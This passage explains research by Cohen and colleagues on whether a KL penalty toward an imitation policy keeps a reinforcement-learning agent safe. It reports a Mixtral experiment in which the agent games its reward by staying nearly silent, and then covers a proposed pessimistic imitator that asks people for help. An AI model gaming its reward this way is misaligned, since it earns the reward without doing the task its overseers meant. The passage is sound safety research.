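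Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. With a KL budget of 20 for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say almost nothing, because an empty exchange counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, and staying silent after that added little. Another language model preferred the base policy's conversations to the agent's in 89% of comparisons at this budget, and in 85% at a budget of 10.

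The experiment shows that an agent can use a small budget to lock an imitator into simple behavior that people would rarely show. It doesn't show a catastrophic failure, and the result comes from a handful of training runs on one task. The theorem describes an imitator that no one can build, although Cohen and colleagues argue that if such a careful reasoner fails, that is a warning about practical ones.

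One proposal is to replace the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of people's behavior assigns to it, and uses the leftover probability to ask a person for help. If one explanation gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives 60% and 40%, the imitator uses 60% and 10% and asks for help the remaining 30% of the time. As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, no action gets a higher probability than people would give it. A KL limit relative to this imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to people, and it forbids anything people would never do.

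In theory, requests for help become rare as the imitator learns. Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal because they know of no practical way to compute it. An ensemble of models might approximate the set of plausible explanations, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that it covers every important possibility.
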